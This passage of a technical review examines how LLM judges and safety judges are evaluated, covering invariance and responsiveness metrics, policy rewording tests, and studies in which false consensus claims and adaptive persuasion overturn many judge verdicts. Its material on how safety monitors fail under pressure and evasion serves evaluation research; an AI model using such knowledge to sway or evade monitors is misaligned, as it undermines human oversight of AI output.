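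FBI measured the responsiveness of LLM judges, and included controls, two years before Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no earlier evaluation had measured it. Chen and colleagues' contribution is to report both invariance and responsiveness for each judge, and to compare judges with similarly high invariance.

### Why invariance implies nothing about responsiveness

Invariance, S, is again the probability that a verdict stays the same after a random edit that should not change it. Responsiveness, R, is its counterpart:

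$$R = P\big(J(x) \neq J(Tx)\big) \text{ for edits } T \text{ that change the correct verdict}.$$

The judge that always answers "safe" has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that reverses its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination in between is also possible. S and R are measured on different sets of edited items, so a judge could keep its verdict on any chosen share of one set and change it on any chosen share of the other. Such a judge would be artificial, but the proof shows that no amount of testing for invariance puts a limit on R.

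R is also hard to interpret without S. A judge that can't tell the two kinds of edit apart changes its verdict equally often after both, so R = 1 − S. A judge that decides each yes/no verdict by coin toss has R = 0.5, which would look respectable to anyone who didn't know that S is also 0.5.

A judge can have high values of both S and R and still be inaccurate. Suppose a judge always returns the opposite of the correct yes/no verdict. Its verdict changes exactly when the correct verdict does, so S and R are both 1. Under Gardner's rule, which requires every answer to be right, this judge would fail every contrast set.

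### Three annotators decide what changed

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some of their edits widened the claim to cover more cases, and others strengthened it without adding cases. For example, in the sentence "The method may improve flood forecasts in this river basin," changing "this river basin" to "all river basins" widens the claim, and changing "may improve" to "improves" strengthens it.

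Language models wrote the edits, and models from a different family checked that the facts and style had stayed the same. Three annotators then decided whether each edit had changed the correct verdict. They saw both versions in random order, without knowing which was the original, and said which one, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported.

An earlier attempt shows why people had to do this. The researchers had let the checking model discard any edit that it judged had not widened the claim. It rejected all twelve strengthened claims that had otherwise passed, each time reporting a change but classifying it as unimportant. A test made only of edits that models detect would have made the judges look more responsive than they are.

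The annotators labelled 478 pairs, and any two of them gave the same answer about 85% of the time. The majority confirmed the intended change in 246 of the 288 edits meant to alter the meaning. Chen and colleagues had decided beforehand to drop any type of edit with agreement below 75%.

Two supposedly harmless types fell below that threshold. Agreement was 69% for padding, which lengthens a sentence without adding content, and 40% for elaboration, which adds a clause restating something already named.

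Part of the problem was that the model that wrote the padding kept inserting phrases like "as is well known", which sound like filler but add a claim that was not in the evidence. For 67% of the sentences in one batch of 46, a majority of annotators thought the edit had changed how much was claimed. After the researchers filtered out such phrases, the figure was 11%.

Agreement didn't improve, though, because the annotators also disagreed about whether explaining a term, as in "aerosols, the artificially designed particles", changes what a sentence claims. One thought it does and marked 32 of the 46 sentences accordingly. The other two almost never did. The instructions hadn't covered the question, and it isn't obvious who was right.

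So S in this study comes from 96 changes of layout, register and clause order, and from no edits designed to change length.

### Judges that rarely change their verdicts

Each of the seven judges graded the claims, and Chen and colleagues turned the grades into verdicts with a cut-off chosen to keep S at 0.90 or above. (Moving the cut-off trades S against R.)

| Judge | S | R | R, widened claims | R, strengthened claims |
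|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

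On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the harmless edits and 31.9% of the edits that changed the meaning. They could tell the two apart to some extent, since a judge that couldn't would have had an R of about 0.055. But they missed about two thirds of the changes in meaning, and even the best judge missed 44%.

Chance variation doesn't explain these figures. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated its own grade on the same item only 41% of the time, but this inconsistency also affected its verdicts after harmless edits. Only 8.3% of those verdicts changed, compared with 56.1% after edits that mattered.

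True responsiveness is probably higher than R, because a judge may grade the stronger claim more harshly without crossing the cut-off that would change its verdict. The ranking of the judges is also rough. GLM-4.7 Flash gave such coarse grades that only two cut-offs were usable, so its S stayed at 0.979, though a slightly lower S might have come with a higher R. The study gives no R for people grading in the same way, so we don't know how far the judges fall short of a careful reader. Most of the seven are small, inexpensive models, and a frontier model might do much better.

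All seven judges responded more to widened claims than to strengthened ones, but the gap ranged from 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.222 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The average gap was 0.121, with a 95% interval from 0.052 to 0.189. The results for individual types of edit are less consistent.

| Edit | Intended effect | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Widens | 44.5% |
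| Change "some" to "all", or similar | Widens | 44.5% |
| Drop the conditions of the observation | Strengthens | 37.9% |
| Present one observation as a general fact | Widens | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Widens | 29.9% |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | Strengthens | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Strengthens | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | None | 8.4% |
| Use a more formal register | None | 5.3% |
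| Change the layout | None | 2.9% |

Chen and colleagues predicted that strengthened claims would be harder to catch because deleting a hedge or a condition leaves no trace in the sentence. The results don't fit this explanation well. Judges missed an added "substantially" almost as often as a deleted hedge, even though the added word is an obvious trace. They also caught dropped conditions, which leave no trace, more often than two of the four ways of widening a claim. Judges most often missed edits that change a word of certainty or degree. The researchers concede that grouping the edits roughly this way accounts for 50% of the variation between types, compared with 40% for their own grouping. Seven types of edit are too few to show which grouping is right.

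They also write in their abstract that telling a model to be accurate has opposite effects on the two kinds of claim, but they didn't measure those effects.

### What agreement with human labels can hide

Developers usually validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with a public set of labels. Chen and colleagues asked how much of that agreement a program could achieve using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and short runs of characters. The program learned from part of each label set, then predicted which of two answers the remaining labels favoured.

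| Label set | Labels the program guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

A fifth set, HelpSteer2, has no comparable figure because its answers were rated one at a time. Random guessing would score 50%, so surface features added 5 to 17 percentage points.

RewardBench's designers tried to stop models from succeeding by preferring long answers. But in the published set, the shorter answer is right in 59.7% of pairs, so a reward model can beat chance by always picking the shorter one. RM-Bench did best, probably because Liu and colleagues gave right and wrong answers the same range of styles.

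A judge could match two thirds of the MT-Bench votes by relying on surface features, though these figures don't show that any judge does. Surface features aren't always false cues, since longer answers may contain useful detail. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how far people's agreement with a set of labels exceeds the program's. If people matched 80% of the labels and the program 67%, only 13 percentage points would be left for distinguishing a judge that reads for content from one that relies on surface features.

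The labels were much worse than these in a corpus from an overlapping group of researchers. Each label depended only on which process had produced the text, and the same kind of program guessed 99.6% of them. Even if every label were correct, a judge's agreement with them would tell us almost nothing about how it judges. Making small edits to a text avoids much of this problem because both versions share most of their surface features.

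### Rewriting a safety policy

A tester can also change the criterion and keep the item fixed. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then decide whether the agent behaved safely. Dev and colleagues' harness edits the outputs being judged, but here the researchers edited the policy, making some changes that should affect the verdict and others that should not.

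The equivalent rewrites changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions to the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, including strictness, coverage and exceptions. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three found no difference on any point, and 97% passed on the first attempt.

That agreement is remarkably high, and some of the rewrites are debatable. One published example replaces "private information" with "confidential data" and "authorization" with "consent", which a lawyer might not accept as equivalent.

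To test whether verdicts change when they should, the researchers wrote a strict and a lenient policy covering the same six kinds of harm. Under the strict policy, the judge should answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and under the lenient one it should lean towards "safe".

| Judge | Rerun floor | Excess flip rate, equivalent rewrites | Highest excess for one type of rewrite | Flip rate, strict to lenient |
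|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 2.7 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 6.4 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 9.1 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 10.4 points | 35.0% |

Changing the sentence structure had an effect of 10.4 points on Gemini, which is higher than the 9.1% that the abstract gives as the largest effect of an equivalent rewrite. The 9.1% is the effect on DeepSeek of moving the exceptions to the front. For GPT-5.4-mini, the average effect of the three rewrites was not statistically significant.

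In one case, an agent had republished public-health material from a website. The dataset's human annotators labelled this safe. DeepSeek agreed in all three runs with the original policy, and also when the policy's sentences were put in the passive. When the policy was reworded with synonyms, or its exceptions were put first, DeepSeek answered "unsafe", and its explanation cited the agent's lack of permission to use copyrighted text. Its explanation for the passive version did not mention copyright.

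Adding irrelevant notes to the policy, such as version numbers and audit dates, also changed verdicts, between 2.5% and 10.5% of them depending on the judge. These figures don't subtract the rerun floor, but 35 of the 43 changed verdicts went from "safe" to "unsafe", an imbalance that random variation would be unlikely to produce. Perhaps the notes made the policy look more official and therefore stricter.

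### Do judges confuse rewording with a change of policy?

Changing the policy from strict to lenient affected verdicts 3 to 20 times as much as the most disruptive equivalent rewrite for each judge, even after subtracting the rerun floor from the strict-to-lenient rate. Of the 398 verdicts that changed when the policy became lenient, 397 changed in the right direction, from "unsafe" to "safe". These results contradict the researchers' conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength" and can't tell them apart.

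Some rewrites weakened the policy slightly, for example from "must not" to "should avoid". For these, the excess flip rate was 1.0 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 4.9 for Claude, −2.5 for DeepSeek and 6.1 for Gemini. These figures are close to those for equivalent rewrites, except for DeepSeek, which responded more to moving an exception than to weakening a prohibition. But a slightly weaker rule changes the correct verdict only in borderline cases, so a low flip rate may be right.

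A more serious problem is that the judges changed many verdicts that apparently should have stayed the same. In one of the datasets, every case has two human labels, one by a strict standard and one by a lenient standard. The researchers call a case clear if the labels agree and ambiguous if they differ. Going by these labels, a judge that moves from a strict policy to a lenient one should change its verdict on the ambiguous cases and keep it on the clear ones. The judges changed between 34% and 78% of their verdicts on ambiguous cases, only somewhat more than the 30% to 68% they changed on clear cases. Claude changed 34% on ambiguous cases and 31% on clear ones.

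Whenever a verdict on a clear case changed, one of the two verdicts contradicted both human labels. This suggests that the judges were following the policy's general tone more than working out what it implied for each case. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the human labellers had not used these policies. Someone who followed the instruction to answer "unsafe" when in doubt might also have changed their mind about some of the clear cases.

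The researchers also report that between 18% and 43% of all flips in the rewriting test were on clear cases with an equivalent policy, and they call these flips unreasonable. These percentages are shares of flips, not of verdicts, so a judge that flipped only twice, once on a clear case with an equivalent policy, would score 50%.

The share also depends on the mix of items and rewrites. For Claude and DeepSeek, two thirds of the labelled cases were clear, and three of the five main kinds of rewrite were equivalent. If flips were spread randomly across cases and rewrites, about 40% would count as unreasonable. Claude's share was 31% and DeepSeek's was 43%, so DeepSeek's flips were no more common on ambiguous cases than chance would predict.

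The excess flip rate on clear cases alone is easier to interpret, because the difficulty of the cases can't explain it. The rates were small, at 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini.

### The frontier judge

The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger OpenAI model, on 200 cases. Equivalent rewrites changed its verdicts 0.8 percentage points less often than reruns did. Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 59% of its verdicts, all from "unsafe" to "safe". The results show no sign that rewording and a real policy change affect this judge similarly.

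Even so, 31% of its flips counted as unreasonable, and the researchers conclude that greater capability doesn't remove the problem. But the model's rerun floor was 6.3%, and the unreasonable flips include those that would have happened without any rewrite. Since there were no excess flips overall, random variation could account for most of the unreasonable ones. An unstable verdict on a clear case is still a fault, but a different one from being swayed by wording. Results from one model also can't show whether larger judges are generally more stable.

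### Can one score summarise a judge?

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* combines its results into a Policy Invariance Score:

$$\text{PIS} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - 5\,[\,0.4\,\Delta + 0.3\,(1 - D) + 0.3\,U\,]\big).$$

Here Δ is the excess flip rate for equivalent rewrites (or zero if negative), D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go from "unsafe" to "safe", and U is the share of flips that count as unreasonable. GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.54, Claude 0.47 and DeepSeek 0.28. Gemini scores between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how you count the replies that the researchers' program couldn't read.

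U accounts for about 90% of the score DeepSeek loses and all of the score GPT-5.6 Sol loses. This is why GPT-5.6 Sol scores lower than GPT-5.4-mini, even though it had no excess flips and responded to the lenient policy about as strongly as GPT-5.4-mini did.

The score also ignores how often verdicts change when they should, because D records only the direction of the changes. Suppose a judge changes just two verdicts in the whole test. One goes from "unsafe" to "safe" under the lenient policy, and the other is on an ambiguous case after "must not" becomes "should avoid". Then Δ = 0, D = 1 and U = 0, so this judge gets a perfect score of 1 even though it hardly responds to the policy. The researchers say a judge that ignores the policy should fail their test, but their formula doesn't ensure this.

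A judge's score can also change a great deal with the policy. Repeating the test with a second base policy raised DeepSeek's score from 0.28 to 0.66, and GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate went from the smallest of the four small judges to the largest. The researchers recommend testing a judge with the policy it will use, and publishing the separate results next to the score so that readers can weight them differently.

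Chen and colleagues argue that no single score can tell a valid judge from a broken one. Their main example is the average of S and R, which gives 0.5 both to a judge that never changes its verdict and to one that always does. As stated, the argument goes too far. Consider

$$S + R - 1.$$

This score is zero for both of those judges, for the coin-tosser, and for any other judge that can't tell the two kinds of edit apart. The average judge in their study scores 0.264. A single score can therefore reveal a judge that doesn't read what it is given.

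The score still doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistakes. A judge with S = 0.945 and R = 0.319 and a judge with S = R = 0.632 both score 0.264. The first misses about two thirds of the changes that matter but rarely changes its verdict after edits that should make no difference. The second catches almost two thirds of the changes that matter but also changes its verdict after more than a third of the irrelevant edits.

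## The trade-off between invariance and responsiveness

A developer can make a judge more invariant by making its verdicts harder to change, but the judge then becomes less responsive. The judge can become both more invariant and more responsive if the developer makes it better at telling relevant edits from irrelevant ones.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose a judge scores an essay, and an edit shifts the score towards the pass mark. Irrelevant edits shift it by 0 on average and relevant ones by 1. In both cases the shifts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The verdict changes if the shift exceeds a threshold t, the distance between the original score and the pass mark. Invariance S and responsiveness R are then

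$$S = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t}{\sigma}\right), \qquad R = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-t}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Standard deviation σ | Threshold t | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The first three rows describe one judge with three thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 nearly eliminates unwarranted changes, but the judge then misses half of the relevant edits. Halving the standard deviation eliminates just as many unwarranted changes and makes the judge more responsive.

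To compare judges with different thresholds, we can use

$$\Phi^{-1}(S) + \Phi^{-1}(R) = \frac{1}{\sigma},$$

which doesn't contain t. The seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested averaged 0.945 and 0.319, which gives 1.13. If this model fitted them, a lower threshold could have given about 0.71 for both. The strict cut-off would then explain part of their low responsiveness, but even at 0.71 they would miss 29% of the changes that matter.

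Some of the variation in σ comes from irrelevant features. If a judge of correctness gives a bonus for bold type, removing the bold type can make a good answer fail, and adding it can offset the penalty for a new error. Ignoring bold type reduces both kinds of mistake, so it involves no trade-off. Chance variation causes similar mistakes, and averaging several readings reduces them, also without a trade-off.

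Ignoring a feature can make judgements worse when the feature is informative. By Good's theorem, an ideal reasoner who ignores an accurate reputation can't expect to do better than one who uses it, and may do worse.

### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

Image recognition researchers studied this problem between 2018 and 2020, before LLM judges existed. Their field was preoccupied with adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier changes its label. The usual defence was adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from altered images with their original labels.

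Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated the opposite failure. They built a network F that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of numbers from which it can reconstruct the image exactly. The first 1,000 numbers, $z_s$, are the scores for 1,000 classes and determine the label. The remaining numbers, $z_n$, play no part in the label. Jacobsen and colleagues took the class scores from one image and the remaining numbers from another, and ran the network backwards:

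$$x^* = F^{-1}\big(z_s(x_1),\, z_n(x_2)\big).$$

The new image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first. The network was no worse than others of its day, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4% for the widely used ResNet-18. A search also found images like this one for an ordinary network that can't run backwards.

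They attribute this to standard training, which rewards correct labels however the network arrives at them. Once a few features predict the label, training does little to make the network learn the others. To show this, they added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a position that revealed the digit. Two networks labelled every training image correctly, but mislabelled 57% and 74% of new images without the pixel. Adding a training penalty for leaving information about the label in the unused numbers cut the first network's error rate from 57% to 35%.

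This part also applies readily to reward models, which could learn to look for the boxed results in Wu and colleagues' mathematics questions and ignore the mathematics.

Adversarial training can make the problem worse. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reported that classifiers trained to withstand small alterations missed more changes in content than undefended ones. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

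Developers had defined an alteration as harmless if it was small, for instance if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the size of an alteration doesn't reliably show whether it changes the digit. Altering 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5, while moving the whole digit slightly to one side alters many more and leaves it a 3. If the size limit is below the smallest alteration that changes the digit, larger harmless alterations may still fool the classifier. With a higher limit, the classifier is trained to ignore an alteration that changes the right answer.

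Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of the test images, to keep its correct label under any alteration within a limit of 0.4. They wrote a program that altered 100 digits within this limit, using the nearest image of a different digit as a guide, and one of the researchers altered 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images.

The classifier agreed with people on 63% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. People had given new labels to 37% and 88% of these images, respectively, so a classifier that never changed its labels would have scored the same. The guarantee held, but the label it guaranteed was no longer right for many of these images.

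When people gave one of the program's images a new label, an undefended classifier agreed with them 51% of the time. Five defended classifiers agreed between 8% and 27% of the time, although some of their defences were not designed for alterations this large.

Later work reduced the conflict but did not remove it. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained digit classifiers on both kinds of alteration and tested them on 100 images of each kind.

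| Training | Correct after harmless alterations | Correct after the digit changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 80% |
| With harmless alterations | 89% | 58% |
| With both kinds together | 79% | 71% |

Training on both kinds recovered more than half of the lost responsiveness but lowered resistance to harmless alterations by ten points. It also required people to label the altered images. When Rauter and colleagues instead used the often incorrect labels from the program that had altered the images, the ordinary classifier's accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

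In *Do Counterfactual Examples Complicate Adversarial Training?*, Yeats, Darwin and colleagues (2024) used a more modern image generator to make small edits that change an image's true class. Classifiers trained to be robust still did very poorly on the edited images.

### The same conflict in text

In text, too, the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it should change the judgement, so a developer who trains a judge to ignore small edits will teach it to ignore some that matter.

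The conflict disappears if irrelevant edits are defined as those that preserve the correct verdict, but then someone has to identify them. Tramèr and colleagues proved that there is no easy way to automate this by measuring the distance between items. If a measure always put items with the same correct label closer together than items with different labels, anyone could classify a new item by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Constructing such a measure is therefore as hard as classifying the items correctly.

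*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) found a similar trade-off in two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. One test replaced words with synonyms, which should not change the verdict, and the other replaced a single word with its antonym, which usually should. The table gives BERT's error rates.

| Training | Wrongly changed after synonyms | Wrongly unchanged after an antonym | Accuracy on original items |
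|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 84.0% |
| Random synonym swaps | 10.6% | 63.3% | 83.8% |
| Synonym swaps chosen to fool the model | 21.7% | 56.5% | 84.4% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 25.7% | 34.3% | 84.7% |

Training on random synonym swaps had the same effect as a higher threshold. BERT changed its judgement less often without good reason, but it also missed more changes that should have affected its judgement. Training on both synonym and antonym swaps reduced both errors, as better discrimination would. This combined training makes the model's internal representation of a sentence more like that of its synonym version and less like that of its antonym version.

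In the third row, choosing synonym swaps to fool the model cut the first error by 15 percentage points without increasing the second, though this result comes from a single training run. So even training on synonyms alone doesn't have to reduce responsiveness. However, the tests used the same kinds of swaps as training, and a model that has learned to detect antonyms might still miss a deleted condition.

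Current LLM judges may have similar faults, though not from this kind of training. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models 50 programming problems, some with words deleted or a key term changed, such as "max" to "min". The models often ignored both kinds of edit. However, the models were writing programs rather than judging, and they may have been repeating solutions they remembered, since the problems came from a popular website.

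### When someone challenges a verdict

The relevant edits discussed so far change the item. A challenge leaves the item unchanged but adds something to the conversation, which may be a reason or only pressure. The judge should look again if someone points out that a proof divides by zero, but may have nothing new to consider when someone merely repeats that the verdict is wrong.

Many challenges are somewhere in between. Imagine a judge who is 80% sure of a yes/no verdict and learns that two colleagues have independently reached the opposite one. If each colleague is right 70% of the time, the odds fall from 4 to

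$$4 \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^2 \approx 0.73,$$

or a probability of 42%. The judge should change the verdict without having heard a single argument. But if the colleagues don't exist, the same change is a mistake, and a language model that knows only what the conversation contains usually can't check.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested how nine models respond to challenges on 14 judging tasks. The tasks included deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, whether a text is toxic and whether a machine wrote it. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the same input, added a random string that the judge was told to ignore, or reversed the order of two opposing arguments. Each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts on average.

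They then challenged the verdicts in five ways, for up to ten turns of conversation. The table shows the share of yes/no verdicts that changed, averaged over the models and datasets.

| Type of challenge | After one turn | After ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Appeal to expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| False claim of consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% |
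| Another model adapting its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% |

After ten turns, a counterargument had changed slightly fewer verdicts than mild doubt, which offers no argument. A false claim of consensus was the most effective of the fixed challenges.

*Jagged Judges* reports as its main result that fixed challenges changed 25–71% of verdicts. This is the range across yes/no tasks for the false claim of consensus, averaged over the nine models. It isn't directly comparable with the 2–9%, which is a range across models. The corresponding figure for adaptive persuasion, 62–91%, counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded. That is the relevant figure for someone who can try several persuaders, but a single persuader succeeded much less often.

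After one fixed challenge, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts and Claude 4.6 Sonnet 26%, at least five times their baseline rates of change on a rerun. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%, hardly more than its baseline of about 6%. Claude 4.6 Opus had the lowest baseline, at 2%, but changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure. A judge with a low baseline may therefore still change many of its verdicts when challenged.

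The researchers chose most of the items because judges were likely to be uncertain about them, which raises these rates. When they repeated one yes/no safety task with randomly chosen items, fixed challenges changed 12–20% of verdicts instead of 18–29%. Adaptive persuasion was as effective as before, at 70%. The researchers did not compare the judges with people, who might also give way on difficult items.

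### Changes away from the truth

Five of the six datasets have labels that the researchers treat as correct. Under fixed challenges, 56% to 63% of the changes moved away from the correct label, and under adaptive persuasion 70% did. The researchers conclude that the models' tendency to give in outweighs accurate reassessment.

Whether that conclusion follows depends on how accurate the judges were at first. Suppose a challenge changes 30 of a judge's 100 yes/no verdicts, 18 from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by six points and 60% of the changes are harmful, however many verdicts were right at first. If 60 were right, the judge changed 30% of its right verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones, so its changes didn't distinguish between them. If 80 were right, it changed 22.5% of its right verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones, so it was much more likely to change a verdict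 that was wrong.

The test also challenges every verdict, right or wrong. In practice, people may object more often to mistakes, in which case challenges would do less harm. The test is closer to a situation where someone wants a particular outcome and objects to any unfavourable verdict.

*Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) reports similar results for two older judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which compared 100 pairs of answers. The judges were very consistent when asked again neutrally, but when a challenge favoured the answer they had rejected, they reversed 49% of their verdicts, and 64% of these reversals were harmful.

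A second experiment suggests that the judges weren't simply obeying the challenge. Dutta and Moharir chose which answer the challenge would favour without regard to the judge's verdict, so it should have supported the verdict about half the time. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but they chose the favoured answer no more often than after a neutral request to reconsider. About as many verdicts must therefore have moved away from that answer as towards it. This is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, from which one would expect roughly 24% of verdicts to move towards the favoured answer and few to move away. The challenge may have led the judges to change their verdicts without making them more likely to choose the answer it favoured.

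### Stubborn and well-founded judges

A judge that keeps its verdict under pressure may have good reasons for it or may be ignoring the conversation. A test can't distinguish these cases if none of its challenges gives the judge a good reason to change its verdict.

To separate the two, a tester also needs sound objections to wrong verdicts. In this invented example, three judges each start with 80 right verdicts out of 100. The tester makes an empty challenge to each right verdict and points out the mistake in each wrong one.

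| Judge | Right verdicts changed | Wrong verdicts changed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Pliable | 30% | 30% | 62% |
| Well-founded | 5% | 90% | 94% |

The stubborn judge looks best if the test contains only empty challenges. The full test should also include unsound objections that are as long, detailed and confident as the sound ones. Otherwise a judge could succeed by giving way to anything that looks like an argument.

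A tester can also vary whether the judge receives a reason before or after giving a verdict, since the order of evidence shouldn't affect the conclusion. If the judge counts a missing control against a paper when a note mentions it at the start, but dismisses the same note after giving a verdict, it is defending its verdict.

Another approach is to weaken the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) adds noise to numerical data that a language model has to judge, and treats the judge as untrustworthy if it doesn't respond to large changes. If the judge is just as sure of its verdict after the figures have become meaningless, it wasn't relying on them. But a judge that does respond may still not understand the data, since it might only be reacting to their strange appearance.

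Judges' explanations are less useful here. Dutta and Moharir found that judges who reversed a verdict often gave reasons that overlapped little with their original ones, and they suggest that the judges were rationalising. But a judge convinced by a good objection would also give new reasons, so a reader has to check whether those reasons are correct and bear on the item. The judges' stated confidence didn't help either, because it was high even for verdicts that were easy to overturn.

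### The cost of each error

The best threshold depends on how often relevant changes occur and what each kind of mistake costs. In the model at the start of this section, let p be the share of changes that are relevant, a the cost of an unwarranted change of verdict and m the cost of missing a relevant change. The average cost is

$$(1-p)\,a\,(1-S) + p\,m\,(1-R),$$

and it is lowest at

$$t^* = \frac12 + \sigma^2 \ln k, \qquad k = \frac{(1-p)\,a}{p\,m}.$$

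| k | S and R if σ = 0.5 | S and R if σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.46 and 0.98 | 0.93 and 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.98 and 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.98 and 0.46 | 0.99 and 0.93 |

When a judge is poor at telling relevant features from irrelevant ones, whether it should lean towards reacting to irrelevant changes or missing relevant ones depends largely on which error is more harmful. A better judge can make few errors of either kind, whichever is more harmful.

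**Ranking models.** A ranking combines many verdicts, so random errors matter less than errors that favour one system. Suppose system X gives the better answer in 60% of comparisons and system Y in the rest. A judge that detects only a third of the differences and otherwise picks at random will choose X 53.3% of the time. X still ranks first, although establishing this takes about nine times as many comparisons as with a perfect judge. A second judge detects every difference but wrongly chooses Y in a fifth of the comparisons X should win, because Y's answers are longer. It chooses X only 48% of the time, so Y ranks first, and adding comparisons makes this wrong ranking look more certain.

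Low responsiveness is harmless here only if the judges miss flaws at the same rate in both systems. Chen and colleagues' judges missed exaggerated certainty more often than exaggerated breadth, so a ranking by such judges could favour a system that sounds too certain over one that generalises too far.

Consistency can also be less valuable than it seems. Feng and colleagues took four votes on each pair of answers, two in each order. Lowering the temperature, which makes Qwen's individual votes more repeatable, also produced more two-two ties. This can happen when a judge reliably favours the answer in one position, because its votes cancel out when the order is swapped. Settling ties by coin toss instead of counting them as no decision shifted the estimated effect of the lower temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points. Whether the more consistent judge was better therefore depended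 partly on how much it matters to reach a decision.

**Screening for harm.** Missing a harmful message is usually far worse than raising a false alarm, but harmful messages may be so rare that the best threshold is not very low. If ten messages in 10,000 are harmful and missing one is as bad as raising 1,000 false alarms, k is almost exactly 1 and the best threshold is 0.5. At that threshold, a judge with σ = 0.5 catches about eight of the ten harmful messages and raises nearly 1,600 false alarms. A judge with σ = 0.25 catches nearly all ten and raises about 230.

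This calculation assumes that nobody is trying to evade the judge. If senders can try several versions of a harmful message, missed changes matter more, and the threshold should be lower.

How readily a judgement should change also depends on the direction of the change. A weak objection may justify holding back a message the judge has called safe, if a person can review it with little effort. It shouldn't justify releasing a message the judge has called harmful, because the sender has an obvious motive for objecting.

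A referee can err by overlooking a flaw, which may mislead everyone who relies on the paper, or by being put off by clumsy English, which may delay a sound result by a year. These errors don't average out for someone submitting a single paper. There is no general reason to prefer one error to the other, so an editor gains more from a referee who is better at telling sound papers from flawed ones than from one who is stricter or more lenient.

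Referees also need to be open to objections, since authors know their own work and can often show that a criticism rests on a misreading. But authors rarely object to being accepted. Suppose a journal rejects 70 of 100 papers, half of the rejected authors object, and the referees give way to a fifth of the objections regardless of merit. The journal then accepts seven more papers, while equally good papers stay rejected because their authors did not object.

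## Methods for making verdicts more invariant

An evaluator can change what a judge receives, how often it judges each item, how it is built or trained, or what happens to its verdicts afterwards. Some of these methods guarantee invariance, but only to certain kinds of edit.

### Removing the feature

Blinding removes a feature before the judge sees the item, as when a journal removes authors' names. Some features can't be removed, because every list has an order and every text has a layout. For these, an evaluator can put every item into one standard form, for example by sorting the options or removing all bold type.

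Both methods have the same guarantee. Let g be the program that removes or standardises the feature. If g turns every version of an item into the same text, so that g(Tx) = g(x) for every edit T in some family, then

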